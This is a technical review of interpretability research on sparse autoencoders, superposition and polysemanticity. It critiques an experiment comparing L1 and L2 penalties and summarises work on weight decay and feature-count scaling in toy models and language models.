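*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, by Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), makes the related observation that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it fires as often as that feature occurs. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so if an SAE has one latent per feature and L0 is wrong, the latents can't all match the frequencies of their features.

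In the 50-feature model, the mean absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using this minimum to choose L0 for real networks. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one with the best sparse-probing results, and they conclude that the L0 of most SAEs in common use is too low.

The cosine score's dependence on the SAE's L0 is useful for choosing L0 but is a problem for measuring entanglement. The true features in these models do not overlap, so all of the variation in the score comes from the SAE. Suppose a regulariser raises a model's number of active features from 11 to 18, and a researcher trains an SAE with $K = 11$ on both the original and the regularised model. The SAE trained on the regularised model will probably look more entangled, even if the features in both models are perfectly separate.

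Real layers may not have a correct L0. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, with no bend to mark the right setting, and treats this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. The toy results weaken that argument because, if reconstruction error can favour a wrong dictionary, plotting it is a poor way to find the right one.

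Even a correct dictionary can give wrong activations when features are not sparse. In an example from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, one feature has a dimension to itself and the value 0.5, while an antipodal pair shares another dimension with the values 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE reads 0.5 for the first feature and 0.2 and 0 for the pair, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest. Cui and colleagues show that full recovery is possible when features are so sparse that they hardly ever coincide. (The SAE is not really to blame here, since the pair had already partly cancelled inside the host.)

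The count has the same problem. If each feature in the same layout independently has the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, $F$ is almost exactly 3 at $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.5$, half of each paired feature's occurrences cancel and $F$ is 2.83. A regulariser that only made features fire more often could therefore lower the count a little.

### Different runs, different latents

Two SAEs with identical settings can learn different dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learned substantially different features. It also cites a later finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction. If so, $F$ may vary less across seeds than the individual directions do, because it gives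 little weight to latents with small shares.

Their own experiments vary the amount of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. To match latents, they paired the two dictionaries one-to-one by encoder direction, then again by decoder direction. A latent counts as shared if both pairings agree and both cosines are at least 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

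| Activations used | Shared latents, ReLU SAE | Shared latents, BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

With 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the full-data SAE, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same latents. Agreement between seeds is probably lower than the table suggests. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights.

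One proposed remedy is to penalise the SAE's weights as well as its activations. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) first tests this on MNIST images of handwritten digits, which the SAEs reconstruct directly, with no host network. Each SAE had 1,568 latents for 784 pixels, decoder columns of length 1, and encoder and decoder weights that started out equal. Across three seeds, 1.7% of the live latents were shared without a weight penalty, 14.1% with an L1 penalty and 22.5% with an L2 penalty.

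Jedryszek and Crook then trained TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M, where an L2 weight penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. With 40 active latents per input, the penalty also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. They suspect that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

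The success rate of steering, which adds a latent's direction to the host's activations to change its output, rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the second figure leaves out the 115 of the 300 sampled latents for which the language model gave no valid description. If those count as failures, the rate is 8.0%.

The penalty also changed the measured overlap, although the host stayed the same. In a layer of 512 dimensions, random directions have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.035. With 40 active latents, the penalty lowered the score from 0.043 to 0.036, close to the random value, but most of that drop came from dead latents. Among live latents, the score fell only to 0.042. With 320 active latents, the score among live latents fell from 0.035 to 0.028.

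Autoencoders trained from different seeds can also learn the same wrong latents. Hedging lowers the reconstruction error, so separate runs should all tend towards it. Stability across seeds rules out some accidents of training, but it does not establish that a latent matches a feature in the host model.

### When the host's activations shrink

As the earlier weight-decay example showed, halving a host's activations makes the same L1 penalty act twice as strongly. The general rule follows from the loss. Suppose a regulariser multiplies every activation by a constant $c$ and changes nothing else, so that the new activation is $x' = cx$. Take any SAE for the original activations, keep its weights and multiply its biases by $c$. Every latent and the whole reconstruction then also scale by $c$, and the loss becomes

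$$\|cx - c\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|cz\|_1 = c^2\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\|z\|_1\right)$$

The factor $c^2$ in front does not affect which SAE minimises the loss, so an L1-trained SAE on the shrunken activations behaves as if its penalty were $\lambda/c$. Multiplying all the latents by the same number leaves their shares unchanged, so $F$ changes only because the penalty is stronger.

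For example, a host might have four features at right angles that occur one at a time and equally often, with values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15. If the SAE has the correct dictionary and $\lambda = 0.1$, shrinkage subtracts 0.05 from each latent and $F$ is 2.99. Scaling down all the activations keeps the four features in the same proportions and at the same angles, but it lowers $F$. $F$ falls to 2.73 if the activations halve, and to 2.09 if they shrink to a quarter of their original size, when the weakest latent never fires.

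The sparsity of real SAEs can be quite sensitive to the L1 coefficient. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for a ReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, raising the coefficient from 0.012 to 0.015 lowered L0 from 1,290 to 914. By the formula above, a regulariser that shrank the activations by a fifth would have the same effect as this increase, unless the researcher rescaled the activations before training the SAE.

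Activations ten times larger would make a coefficient of 0.1 act like 0.01. On the sparse parity network, that change determines whether the count levels off or keeps growing. Bereska and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 to compare differently trained host networks and do not mention rescaling the activations, so differences in activation scale could have affected their results.

TopK SAEs avoid the problem because the $K$ largest latents are the same at any scale. (A weight penalty brings it back in a worse form, because the reconstruction error shrinks by $c^2$ while the weight penalty stays the same, making the effective penalty $\lambda_w/c^2$.) But a TopK SAE has the same L0 on every host by construction. If dropout made a host use 60 features at a time instead of 30, a TopK SAE with $K = 40$ would have an L0 of 40 in both cases. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of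 how transformers generalise, restricts its experiments to L1-trained SAEs so that the number of active latents can vary freely.

### An untrained network as a baseline

A reading from a trained host model is hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained network would give. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. One version used the models' weights from before training. In another, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so no word had a consistent representation.

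In the largest model, automated interpretation worked about equally well for the trained and randomised networks, and only the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction quality was also similar for the two kinds of network. So an SAE trained on an untrained network can still produce latents that are easy to describe.

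The likely explanation is that text is already sparse. Any given word appears rarely, and a random network may preserve or even increase this sparsity. Heap and colleagues tested this by passing artificial data through small untrained networks. SAEs could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were dense noise as when they were built from sparse features in superposition. An untrained network can therefore make a layer appear to hold sparse features even when the input had none.

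They did not compute $F$ for these models. L0 could not differ between the trained and randomised networks either, because the TopK SAEs fixed the number of active latents (usually at 32). $F$ would probably exceed the number of neurons in at least some untrained layers, but somebody needs to measure it. Until then, a $\psi$ above 1 is weak evidence that training produced superposition.

Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues took the examples that activate a latent most and calculated the entropy of its activation across words. This is similar to $H(p)$, which is calculated across latents. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as latents responded to ideas that many words can express. In randomised models it was generally lower, because latents responded to only one or a few words.

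*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies a layer's computation by measuring how much each latent at the layer's output depends on each latent at its input. These dependencies were sparser in trained networks than in randomised ones, and the difference was larger with SAEs trained specifically to make the dependencies sparse than with ordinary SAEs.

### Comparing two hosts fairly

All this suggests a procedure for testing whether a regulariser changes the features in a host network:

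1. Train several copies of the regularised and unregularised host from different seeds, and compare copies that perform equally well on unseen data. A host that has learned less of its task may have fewer features for that reason alone.

2. Record the activations of all hosts on the same inputs, and use the same number of them. The method of selection matters too. When Ghosh and colleagues picked widely spread activations from Gemma-2-2B instead of random ones, the average length rose by 19 to 29%, depending on how many they kept. That is enough to alter the effect of an L1 penalty.

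3. Subtract each host's mean activation and divide by a single constant per host, so that the average squared length is the same for all of them. Rescaling each neuron separately would change the angles between features.

4. Fit the same grid of SAEs to every host, with several widths and a wide range of L1 penalties. Add TopK SAEs with several values of $K$ as a check that does not depend on scale.

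5. Compare $F$, L0 and overlap at equal reconstruction quality, measured as the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Rescaling alone is not enough. If one host has four equal features active at a time and another has 16, all at right angles, then after rescaling each feature in the second host is half as large, and the same $\lambda$ acts on it twice as strongly.

6. Train several SAEs on each copy of the host. With $H$ copies and $S$ SAEs per copy, the variance of the average reading is $\sigma_{\mathrm{host}}^2/H + \sigma_{\mathrm{SAE}}^2/(HS)$. More SAEs reduce only the second term, so 15 SAEs on one host cannot replace five hosts with three SAEs each.

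7. Repeat the measurements on untrained versions of each host. Regularisers change the size of the weights, so each host needs its own baseline. Shuffling the weights within each matrix is a good option, because it also keeps the exact zeros that an L1 penalty can produce, which random noise would fill in.

If the regularised hosts have a lower count across the grid, by more than the variation between seeds, the SAE's settings are unlikely to explain the difference. If the order of the two hosts reverses as the width or penalty changes, the experiment has not shown that either has more features. If the difference is just as large between the shuffled networks, it probably comes from the sizes of the weights rather than anything the hosts learned.

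## Do L1 and L2 penalties on a network change how entangled its features are?

An L1 penalty on a host network changes how its features line up with neurons. It is harder to establish whether L1 also makes the feature directions overlap more than an L2 penalty does. A self-published toy experiment is presented as evidence that it does, but the experiment fails to meet most of the conditions for a fair comparison, and the part of its result attributable to the penalty is small enough to be due to chance.

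There is reason to expect L1 and L2 penalties to affect entanglement differently, because only the L1 penalty depends on the direction of a feature vector as well as its length. If a vector of length 1 lies along one neuron's axis, the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. If it spreads evenly over four neurons, each weight is 0.5 and they add up to 2, so the L1 penalty doubles. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases. Rotating all the feature vectors together therefore leaves an L2 penalty unchanged, so it can shorten the vectors but does not push a feature onto a single neuron. For vectors of fixed length, an L1 penalty is lowest when they lie along the axes.

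As one might expect from this, an L1 penalty comes close to giving every feature its own neuron, at least when there are enough neurons.

### Two features on one neuron, with neurons to spare

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* how two unrelated features can end up on the same neuron while other neurons are unused. They call this incidental because it results from the random starting weights, not from a shortage of neurons.

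They used a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues, with $M$ features and $N$ neurons, but made $N$ at least as large as $M$, removed the biases and added an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1, so the hidden activations for feature $i$ are the entries of its vector $w_i$. Summed over the training set, the penalty on activations is therefore the same as an L1 penalty on the weights. The two penalties would differ if several features were active at once.

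The loss is

$$\sum_i \Big[ \big(1 - \|w_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda \|w_i\|_1 \Big]$$

The part with $1 - \|w_i\|^2$ pushes every arrow towards length 1. The sum over $j$ penalises pairs of arrows less than 90 degrees apart, and the rest is the L1 penalty. Now follow the weight $w_{ik}$ that connects feature $i$ to neuron $k$. Leaving aside constant factors and the other features, gradient descent changes its size at the rate

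$$\frac{d|w_{ik}|}{dt} = \big(1 - \|w_i\|^2\big)\,|w_{ik}| - \lambda$$

Growth is proportional to the weight, but the shrinkage is the same for all weights, so any weight above $\lambda / (1 - \|w_i\|^2)$ grows and any weight below it shrinks. For example, suppose a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on two neurons, and $\lambda = 0.07$. The squared length is 0.89, so the threshold is 0.07/0.11, or about 0.64, and the larger weight grows while the smaller one shrinks to zero. In a wide layer, the threshold rises as fewer of a feature's weights remain, which eliminates larger and larger weights until one neuron is left. The gaps between surviving weights only widen, so the feature ends up on the neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

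This takes a training time of about $1/\lambda$. A weaker penalty leads to the same place more slowly.

Since the starting weights are random, two given features have the same winning neuron with probability $1/N$. There are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is $M(M-1)/(2N)$. In half of these, the two features have weights of the same sign on the neuron. Their vectors then have a positive dot product, so the loss pushes both weights down until the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the features form an antipodal pair and sharing the neuron does not increase the loss. The neuron can keep responding positively to dogs, for example, and negatively to aeroplanes. This leaves roughly $M^2/(4N)$ polysemantic neurons at the end of training.

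Lecomte and colleagues checked this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula, and the factor of a quarter was fairly accurate too. The formula gives 64 shared neurons in the narrowest layer and 4 in the widest. Bringing the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 neurons for the same 256 features, so widening the layer is an inefficient fix. As a more efficient one, they suggest duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version of the work, adds that incidental polysemanticity can also come from noise in the neurons.

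### Is the L1 penalty to blame?

An L1 penalty makes a network much less polysemantic than the same network trained without one. Without the penalty, the network has no preferred axes, so its features can point in any direction and nearly every neuron has some weight for nearly every feature. With the penalty, only 64 neurons in a layer of 256 are mixed, or 4 in a layer of 4,096. This still falls short of the ideal of one neuron per feature, but the remaining mixing is not evidence that L1 penalties cause polysemanticity, because $\lambda$ does not appear in the formula.

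By a rough calculation, the penalty concentrates overlap in a few pairs of features without changing the average squared overlap. In a layer much wider than the number of features, the random starting arrows have an average squared cosine of $1/N$. Training without the penalty removes the positive overlaps and leaves the negative ones mostly unchanged, so the average falls to about $1/(2N)$. With the penalty, a fraction $1/(2N)$ of all pairs end up exactly opposite, with a squared cosine of 1, and the rest are at right angles, so the average is again $1/(2N)$.

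Only a measure applied to individual neurons would find the four that respond to both dogs and aeroplanes. The usual measures would miss them. With 4,096 neurons, the mean absolute cosine between features is about 0.006 without the penalty and 0.0001 with it, so a researcher relying on that score would report that L1 had almost abolished entanglement. If the features were equally common and an SAE found them all, the effective feature count $F$ would be 256 and $\psi$ would be 0.06, with or without the penalty.

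Two of the model's assumptions limit how widely the result applies. First, its hidden neurons can take negative values. Ordinary ReLU neurons cannot, so most networks can't store two features on one neuron with opposite signs. Lecomte and colleagues think sharing a neuron could be harmless for other reasons, for instance if the two features never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart. Second, the training inputs never contain two features at once. If dogs and aeroplanes shared a neuron and did appear together, they would cancel, and the network would do better to separate them.

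Even then, the L1 penalty might keep the two features on the same neuron. Suppose one of them develops a small weight $\varepsilon$ on an empty neuron. On inputs containing both features, this improves the reconstruction only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, whereas the penalty rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, the penalty outweighs the improvement and pushes the weight back to zero. So existing collisions could survive occasional co-occurrence, although frequent co-occurrence early in training might stop them from forming. Unrelated features probably co-occur rarely in real data, but how rare co-occurrence must be for collisions to form and persist is an empirical question.

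### A direct comparison of L1 and L2

The self-published experiment tested whether training choices such as the penalty change entanglement as measured by an SAE. Each host network has eight inputs, three hidden layers of 12 neurons and eight outputs. The inputs are eight features, divided into three groups whose members tend to occur together, and about half the features are active on each example. The targets are nonlinear combinations of these features. The L1 and L2 penalties both apply to the host's weights. After training each host, the author fitted an SAE with 16 latents to its hidden activations, always using the same weak L1 penalty on the latents.

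The author varied the penalty, the activation function, the starting weights and the noise added to the hidden layer. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Of the 16 possible combinations, the author ran eight, with ten random seeds for each:

| Penalty on host | Activation | Starting weights | Noise | Mean absolute cosine | Weighted interference | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ReLU | Random | Uniform | 0.295 | 8.70 | 0.0135 |
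| L1 | ReLU | Orthogonal | Uniform | 0.284 | 8.11 | 0.0078 |
| L1 | ReLU | Random | Heavy-tailed | 0.306 | 9.11 | 0.0152 |
| L1 | ReLU | Orthogonal | Heavy-tailed | 0.285 | 8.30 | 0.0076 |
| L2 | ReLU | Random | Heavy-tailed | 0.284 | 8.35 | 0.0058 |
| L2 | GELU | Random | Uniform | 0.263 | 7.14 | 0.0051 |
| L2 | GELU | Orthogonal | Uniform | 0.252 | 6.49 | 0.0046 |
| L2 | GELU | Orthogonal | Heavy-tailed | 0.249 | 6.37 | 0.0048 |

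The main finding comes from comparing the L1 network in the top row with the L2 network that has the same starting weights and noise. Interference is 18% lower in the L2 network (7.14 versus 8.70), and the mean absolute cosine is 11% lower (0.263 versus 0.295). The author takes this as evidence that sparse weights make a network with spare capacity harder to interpret.

But the L2 network in that comparison also uses GELU. Every network with interference below 8 uses GELU, and no L1 network does, so we can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the activation function. Only one pair of networks differs in the penalty alone. Both have random starting weights, heavy-tailed noise and ReLU, and their interference is 9.11 with L1 and 8.35 with L2, a difference of about 8%. If their results vary between seeds as much as those of the top-row network (standard deviation 1.45), this difference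 gives a $t$ value of about 1.2, which could easily occur by chance. An L1 network with orthogonal starting weights also has slightly lower interference (8.11) than the L2 network with ReLU.

The statistics for the headline comparison are also weaker than the author claims. The author reports $t = 2.1$ for the cosine and $t = 2.8$ for interference, with effect sizes (the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation) of about 1.5 to 1.6. With ten seeds in each group, the effect size is $t\sqrt{2/10}$, so the values should be 0.94 and 1.25. A $t$ of 2.8 gives a $p$ value of about 0.012, not below 0.01 as stated. With seven configurations compared against the baseline, the usual correction for multiple tests would require a $p$ value below about 0.007.

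### Were the two penalties equally strong?

L1 and L2 penalties probably do not change how entangled a network's features are, but the author tried each penalty at only one strength and lists a sweep over strengths as future work. Using the same coefficient for both would not make them equally strong. At a weight of 0.2, a penalty of $\lambda |w|$ pulls the weight toward zero with a force of $\lambda$ and a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ with a force of $0.4\lambda$, and the gap is wider for smaller weights.

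The L1 networks also learned the task less well than the L2 networks, and this alone could change what their hidden layers represent. Validation error is 0.0135 for L1 against 0.0051 for L2 in the headline comparison, and 0.0152 against 0.0058 in the matched pair. An L1 penalty weak enough to match the L2 networks' error might have given the same interference, or lower. There is no network without a penalty either, so even a solid difference would not show whether L1 had raised the overlap or L2 had lowered it.

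### What did the autoencoder learn?

The author standardised the activations to a variance of 1 before training the SAE, so an SAE that always returned the mean would have a mean squared error of 1. The reported errors are 0.93 for the L1 network in the headline comparison and 1.44 for the L2 network. Taken at face value, the SAE explained 7% of the variance in the L1 network's activations and did worse than always returning the mean in the L2 network.

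These errors are suspiciously high, because an SAE with 16 latents and a very weak sparsity penalty should reconstruct 12 neurons almost perfectly. If the author summed the errors over the 12 neurons instead of averaging them, a constant prediction would have an error of 12, and the SAEs would have explained a respectable 92% and 88% of the variance. But "mean squared error" normally refers to an average. If the author measured the error on raw activations, or on data scaled differently from the training data, there is no obvious baseline to compare the figures with. It is unclear from the write-up which of these is right, so we can't tell whether the SAE's directions have anything to do with the host network.

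The author suggests that the L2 network has a higher error because it has more features to reconstruct. A simpler possibility is that the SAE fitted this network less well.

The other readings are also compatible with an SAE that learned very little. About seven of the 16 latents (44%) were active on a typical input. The author considers that a healthy level of sparsity, but about half would be active if their directions were random. The Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 116 activates less than 1% of its latents. The chance level for the cosines of random directions in 12 dimensions is 0.235, so all eight dictionaries are slightly less well separated than random ones. The fall from 0.295 to 0.263 is a move towards that random value, which an SAE could also produce if its directions had barely left their starting points. The author also compared the top-row network's score with shuffled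 versions of its own dictionary, and it scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

The interference scores add little independent evidence. The experiment defines importances for the eight features but not for the 16 latents. The reported scores are about the size one would get by giving the latents importances of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on in dictionary order, and random directions would then score about 5.1. If the scores were calculated this way, they use the same cosines as before, squared and given arbitrary weights.

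Finally, the author presents the result as confirming incidental polysemanticity. That theory concerns two features sharing a neuron, but the experiment does not count features per neuron. For eight features and 12 neurons, the theory's formula predicts about one shared neuron, and the winner-take-all process that produces this sharing lowers the mean absolute cosine between features. If L1 raises the cosine in these networks, something else causes the increase.

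### The same loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, measured neurons directly, without an SAE, and found that an L1 penalty on activations made them respond more selectively to single features. In their main task, a fixed random projection compressed 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 input dimensions, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the original features. To score a neuron, they activated each feature alone at full strength and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. A neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature, 0.1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.9. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

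Changing only the learning rate gave networks with the same loss but very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of all the features. So the loss does not determine how mixed the neurons are, and a regulariser could steer training towards a solution with different mixing without raising the loss.

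The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, which suppress weak signals from interfering features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias at around −1. No neuron fires at that value, so there is no gradient. They let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate, then switched the decay off for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. The decay applied only to the biases, so this was not a test of ordinary weight decay.

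At the best of several strengths tested, an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations gave about as many monosemantic neurons as this method. A penalty that was too strong hurt task performance, and one that was too weak left more neurons polysemantic.

This is more consistent with the results of Lecomte and colleagues than it first appears. In both models, an L1 penalty on activations aligns features with neurons, leaving incidental collisions. In the larger model, these collisions hurt performance because ReLU neurons cannot store two features with opposite signs and features regularly occur together. The steered networks still have 65 polysemantic neurons. The number of these neurons follows the width of the input, with 33 at 32 input dimensions and 130 at 128, so it is a coincidence that 65 is very close to the 64 that the collision formula gives for 512 features and 1,024 neurons. Each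 of these neurons responds to most of the features instead of two, and together they make a broad linear adjustment to the output.

As more features became active at once, polysemantic neurons replaced monosemantic ones, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left once the average number of active features was twice the number of input dimensions. The steered networks had slightly lower loss than the unsteered ones when they had more neurons than features, but slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons. In a harder task that required absolute values, the negative starting bias was not always enough, and the biases had to decay more slowly.

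Chen and colleagues have since used biases in a similar way, but in the SAE rather than the host. Their training algorithm adjusts the biases to keep each latent active at an appropriate rate. They prove that the algorithm recovers every feature in data drawn from their statistical model, and they have applied a variant to language models with up to 2 billion parameters.

### Why sparse activations are not enough

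All of these toy networks train on squared error. Under cross-entropy, which language models use, even very sparse activations can leave neurons polysemantic, as in the one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues. The same reasoning extends to a whole layer. Suppose that exactly one of $K$ neurons fires on each input, and that each input contains one feature, which determines the next word. The lowest possible loss is then

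$$H(\text{feature}) - H(\text{neuron})$$

where $H(\text{neuron})$ is the entropy of which neuron fires. The loss is lowest when all the neurons fire equally often, however many features each of them has to cover for that.

With 1,000 equally common features and 100 neurons, the best arrangement gives each neuron ten features, for a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If 99 neurons instead take one feature each and the last takes the other 901, those 99 are perfectly monosemantic, but the loss is 6.13. Activations could hardly be sparser than in this layer, yet training would still favour mixing features. Under squared error, both arrangements have the same loss, 0.9. This difference between the loss functions is why results like those of Jermyn and colleagues may not transfer to language models.

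This argument applies only to layers with fewer neurons than features, because a layer with as many neurons as features can bring the loss to zero by giving each feature its own neuron. Incidental polysemanticity affects layers that have enough neurons for every feature. Language models are generally thought to have far more features than neurons, so the first case is more relevant to them.

The argument concerns penalties and limits on activations, so it does not rule out that a penalty on weights could help. Bricken and colleagues had expected monosemantic networks to be possible, though with a much higher loss, and had thought them still worth building for research. After their attempts with sparse activations, however, they gave up on changing the network itself and turned to SAEs.

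## What does weight decay do to superposition?

Weight decay can reduce superposition by making a network store fewer features, as happens in a toy model with independent features. It can also make the stored features overlap more, as happens in a similar model whose features tend to occur together, like words in real text. In both models the feature vectors can be read directly from the weights, so neither result comes from an SAE.

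### From every feature to one per dimension

The small L1 and L2 experiment used only one strength for each penalty. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, swept weight decay over a wide range. They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but with features of unequal frequency. Feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, and when present its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The probabilities are proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 1$ the tenth most common feature is a tenth as common as the first. Most runs have $M = 1{,}000$ features, with one present on average. The network must compress them into $N$ dimensions, where $N$ is between 10 and 100.

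The parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of the decay. Positive values give ordinary AdamW weight decay, while negative values apply a different rule that pulls every feature's vector towards length 1.

After training, nearly all the vectors had a length close to 0 or close to 1 when $\gamma$ was positive. Liu and colleagues therefore count a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2:

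$$\phi_{1/2} = \frac{\text{number of features with } \|w_i\| > 1/2}{M}$$

At negative $\gamma$, $\phi_{1/2}$ was close to 1, so the network stored almost every feature. At large positive $\gamma$, it fell to about $N/M$, or one feature per dimension, so a layer with 100 dimensions stored about 100 of the 1,000 features. The pattern held for $\alpha$ from 0 (where all features are equally common) to 2.

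The high values of $\phi_{1/2}$ are partly built in, because the rule for negative $\gamma$ pushes vectors towards length 1 and $\phi_{1/2}$ counts vectors longer than 1/2. The sweep also uses ten evenly spaced values of $\gamma$ from −1 to 1, which skip zero; the nearest are about −0.11 and 0.11. It therefore compares shrinking the vectors with stretching them, but includes no network trained without either.

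A network can also look superposed because its training stopped too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so no feature needs to share a dimension. With very sparse inputs, about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. Stopping too early probably does not explain the sweep's results, since Liu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps and found that training their larger networks for up to 80,000 steps did not change the final loss.

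### Why rare features go first

A small calculation shows why shrinking the weights removes rare features before common ones. Suppose a feature has a dimension to itself and a vector of length $r$. Ignoring biases, the network stores the value $f$ as $rf$ and reads it back as $r^2 f$. The average of $f^2$ when the feature is present is 4/3, so with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ the feature adds

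$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,p\,(1 - r^2)^2 + \lambda r^2$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $r^2 = 1 - 3\lambda/(8p)$, or at $r = 0$ if $p$ is below $3\lambda/8$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a feature present on 10% of inputs gets a vector of length 0.98, one present on 1% gets 0.79, and one present on 0.3% gets nothing. A vector of a given length costs the same for every feature, but its benefit is proportional to how often the feature occurs.

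The length exceeds 1/2 exactly when $p$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. If each of the 1,000 features had its own dimension and $\alpha$ were 1, then $\phi_{1/2}$ would count 267 features at $\lambda = 0.001$ and only 26 at $\lambda = 0.01$. (These cutoffs do not carry over to the actual networks, because AdamW rescales the gradients but not the decay.)

The calculation leaves out overlap between features. Once all the dimensions are taken, any new feature interferes with those already stored, so it must be common enough for the benefit of storing it to outweigh both the interference and the weight decay penalty.

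In the smaller networks, weight decay with $\gamma$ near 0.5 came closest to giving each of the $N$ most common features its own dimension. Weaker decay sometimes left superposition in place, while stronger decay removed features that the layer had room for.

### The price of dropping features

Dropping features increases the loss, and the increase is easy to predict. If a network stores the $K$ most common features perfectly and ignores the rest, its expected squared error is

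$$L = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(p_{K+1} + p_{K+2} + \dots + p_M)$$

Liu and colleagues measured losses close to this prediction under weak superposition, where the network stores only about $N$ features. How fast the loss falls with width then depends on how common the features it doesn't store are. If the frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ above 1 and $M$ is much larger than $N$, the loss is roughly proportional to $N^{-(\alpha - 1)}$. For other frequency distributions, the loss need not follow a power law.

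Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss instead comes from interference, which depends on the squared inner products between the feature vectors. Many unit vectors packed into $N$ dimensions have an average squared inner product of about $1/N$, so doubling $N$ roughly halves the loss. In networks with 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions, the loss was proportional to $1/N^k$, with $k$ between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different frequency distributions. It fell faster only when the frequencies were very uneven, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5.

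For example, there might be 50,000 features with $\alpha = 1$, which is close to how word frequencies behave. If a layer stores only as many features as it has dimensions, widening it from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions lowers the loss by about 18%, and halving the loss would take about 7,000 dimensions. Under strong superposition, widening the layer from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions lowers the loss by about half.

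At equal width, the networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that weight decay may therefore be limiting language models' performance, and that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones.

The toy model is a poor test of that suggestion. The networks saw new data at every step, so they could not overfit, and preventing overfitting is one of the main reasons to use weight decay. The task also rewards a network for reconstructing every feature, whereas a network trained on limited data might do better on unseen inputs by dropping rare features that happened to fit its training examples.

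### Output vectors in language models

Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They did not vary the weight decay. They looked at each model's output matrix, which contains one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The model uses this vector to score that token as the next one. Treating each token as a feature, they found that every token's vector had nonzero length, although tokens far outnumber dimensions. They take this as evidence of strong superposition.

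They also found that the average squared cosine between these vectors was roughly $1/N$. When they fitted the models' losses on four text datasets, the width-dependent part of the loss fell as $N^{-0.91}$, close to the toy model's prediction.

Random directions would also give an average of $1/N$, so this average is weak evidence that training arranged the vectors in any particular way. Tokens are also not the features people hope to find inside a model. Shi and colleagues caution that measuring the output matrix does not establish what makes the loss fall with width throughout the network.

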